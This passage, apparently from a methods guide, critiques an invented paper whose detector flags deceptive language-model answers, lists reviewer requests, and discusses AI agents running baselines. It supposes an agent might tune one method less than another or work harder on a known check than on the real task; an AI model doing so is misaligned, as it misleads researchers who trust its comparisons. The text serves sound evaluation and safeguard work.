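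Only the requirement for an untouched test set comes entirely from published standards. The others extend requirements in those standards, and reviewers should present the additions as reasonable requests rather than established rules.

Equal effort is the hardest of these to define. If a new method has five hyperparameters and the baseline has only one, trying the same number of settings for each is not equal effort. A practical rule is to give both the same computing time and let the researchers spend the baseline's share on whatever seems most likely to improve it, such as better prompts or a different layer. They should also use the same rule to decide when to stop tuning each method, because otherwise they may keep tuning the new one until it wins.

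Individual scores are worth releasing even when the code is public. A reader who has each method's score on every case can calculate the paired interval or try another cut-off in minutes, without access to the model. If a test contains dangerous requests, researchers can publish the scores and labels under case numbers and withhold the text.

### A review of an invented paper

Suppose a paper introduces a detector that uses a language model's activations to flag deceptive answers. According to its abstract, the detector "outperforms linear probes and reliably identifies deception in language models". The test set has 120 answers from one model, 60 deceptive and 60 honest. The detector has an AUC of 0.91, and a linear probe has an AUC of 0.88.

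The 120 answers come from 40 fictional scenarios, with three answers to each. The paper reports its own detector's best result from 16 layers of the model, but doesn't state which data were used to choose the layer. The linear probe was tried on one layer with default settings. Each detector was trained once, on answers to other scenarios of the same kind, and no code has been released.

Reviewers should first check whether chance could explain the lead. The AUCs have standard errors of about 0.028 and 0.032 by a standard formula. The standard error of their difference also depends on how correlated the errors in the two AUCs are.

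| Correlation between the errors | 95% interval for the lead of 0.03 |
|---|---|
| 0.6 | −0.02 to 0.08 |
| 0.8 | −0.01 to 0.07 |
| 0.9 | 0.00 to 0.06 |

The interval excludes zero only if the correlation is above about 0.88. The paper doesn't give the correlation, and a reader can't work it out from the two AUCs. Even these intervals are probably too narrow, because answers to the same scenario tend to resemble each other.

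The detector's lead may also come partly from the choice of layer. If all 16 layers are equally good and the errors in their AUCs have a correlation of 0.9, picking the layer that did best on the test set would by itself raise the detector's AUC by about 0.016 on average, roughly half of its lead.

A reviewer could make these requests:

1. Add two simpler rivals. Ask the model whether its answer was truthful and use the probability it gives to "no" as the score. Also train a logistic regression on word counts, in case the deceptive answers simply use different words.
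2. Try the linear probe on the same 16 layers, using the same training answers, and tune its penalty. List every setting you tried for each method.
3. Say which data you used to choose the layer. If you used the test answers, choose it again by cross-validation on the training answers and then test on new scenarios.
4. Give a 95% interval for the difference in AUC. Resample whole scenarios, and score both detectors on the same resampled answers.
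5. Repeat the training and testing on at least five new splits of the scenarios, with a new seed each time. Report the result of each repeat for both detectors.
6. Test all the detectors on another model and on a kind of deception that was absent from training. Report how many deceptive answers each one catches at a 1% false-alarm rate. This will take many more honest answers, because one false alarm in 60 is already 1.7%.
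7. Release each detector's score for every answer, with the label and scenario number.
8. Unless the new results support more, change the abstract to say that the detector scored 0.91 and a linear probe 0.88 on 120 answers from one model, and that the difference could be due to chance.

The first four requests matter most because meeting them could remove the lead. The fifth and sixth matter more if the authors want to keep the word "reliably" or write about language models in general. If the authors drop the comparison and present the paper as a first demonstration, the reviewer should not ask for all of this, but the authors should still report the linear probe's score.

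The authors may prefer to collect more data. If the true lead is 0.03 and the errors have a correlation of 0.6, they need about 760 unrelated answers for an 80% chance of an interval that excludes zero. Christodoulou and colleagues' study of medical imaging provides charts that reviewers can use to estimate the risk of a false claim from the size of the test set and the lead. Those charts cover accuracy and Dice scores, so they would not apply directly to this AUC.

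If the linear probe reaches 0.90 after tuning and the simple question to the model scores 0.89, the paper no longer has good evidence that its detector is better. It might still be worth publishing if the authors show that the detector needs far fewer labelled examples or catches lies that the other two miss.

### Who should run the baselines?

Most of the requests in this example would be easy to meet, because training probes and resampling scores take little computing. Labelling answers is likely to be most of the work. If a person needs two minutes to label each one, the 640 extra answers would take about 21 hours, or 43 if two people label each answer independently. That is a modest amount of work for a claim that a company might rely on. Methods that require retraining the whole language model take much more computing, so it makes sense for reviewers to ask for fewer repeats and accept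 a narrower claim.

The authors should normally run the baselines, because they have the data and know the experiment. But they also have the most to gain if the baselines are weak. Heinze and colleagues suggest publishing a protocol before the study and having different people generate the data, analyse them and evaluate performance. A small team could use a simpler version, in which one member tries to make the baseline beat the new method and does not see the new method's test score until both methods are final. For a phase III claim, an outside team should run the comparison if it can get access to the model.

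Unpaid reviewers can't be expected to spend days on experiments, but AI agents are reducing the work involved. They already help assess papers. In *Is it possible to detect suicide risk on social media?*, a November 2026 review, ChatGPT helped find details of each study's methods and draft the PROBAST+AI ratings, and two people then checked them all. Agents can also write and tune the baselines. In principle this makes equal effort easier to enforce, because a researcher can give an agent the same instructions and computing budget for each method and keep a full record of what it tried.

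However, an agent may put less effort into one method than the other, which would make that method look worse than it is, just as an untuned regression does. This is an inference from the unequal tuning that reviewers have found in comparisons run by people.

The bias could favor either method. An agent might put less work into a new detector because it has seen little code for anything similar, which would make the baseline look too good by comparison. Or it might neglect the baseline because the instructions present the detector as the main project, which would make the detector seem better. If the agent neglects both equally, the difference between their scores may be about right, but both scores will be too low.

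The size of the bias would depend on what work the agent skips. Suppose two methods are equally good, and each one's true AUC varies between settings with a standard deviation of 0.02. If the agent tries 16 settings for one method and 10 for the other, and correctly picks the best of each, the first method's AUC will be only about 0.005 higher on average. Abandoning a working version of one method could bias the comparison far more than trying fewer settings.

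Researchers who use agents for comparisons can take some precautions:

- Call the methods A and B, and leave out which one is new or what it is for. A capable agent may still guess.
- Run the comparison again with the descriptions swapped, and see whether the result changes.
- Record the settings tried, failed runs and computing time for each method.
- Include a task for which a person has already built a good baseline, and check that the agent gets close to its score.
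- Have a person read the code for the losing method, since a bug or an early stop there could decide the result.

The known baseline is probably the most useful of these, because it can reveal poor work even if the agent's records look normal. It should closely resemble the real task, including in how the instructions describe its purpose, or the agent may work harder on the check than on the comparison.
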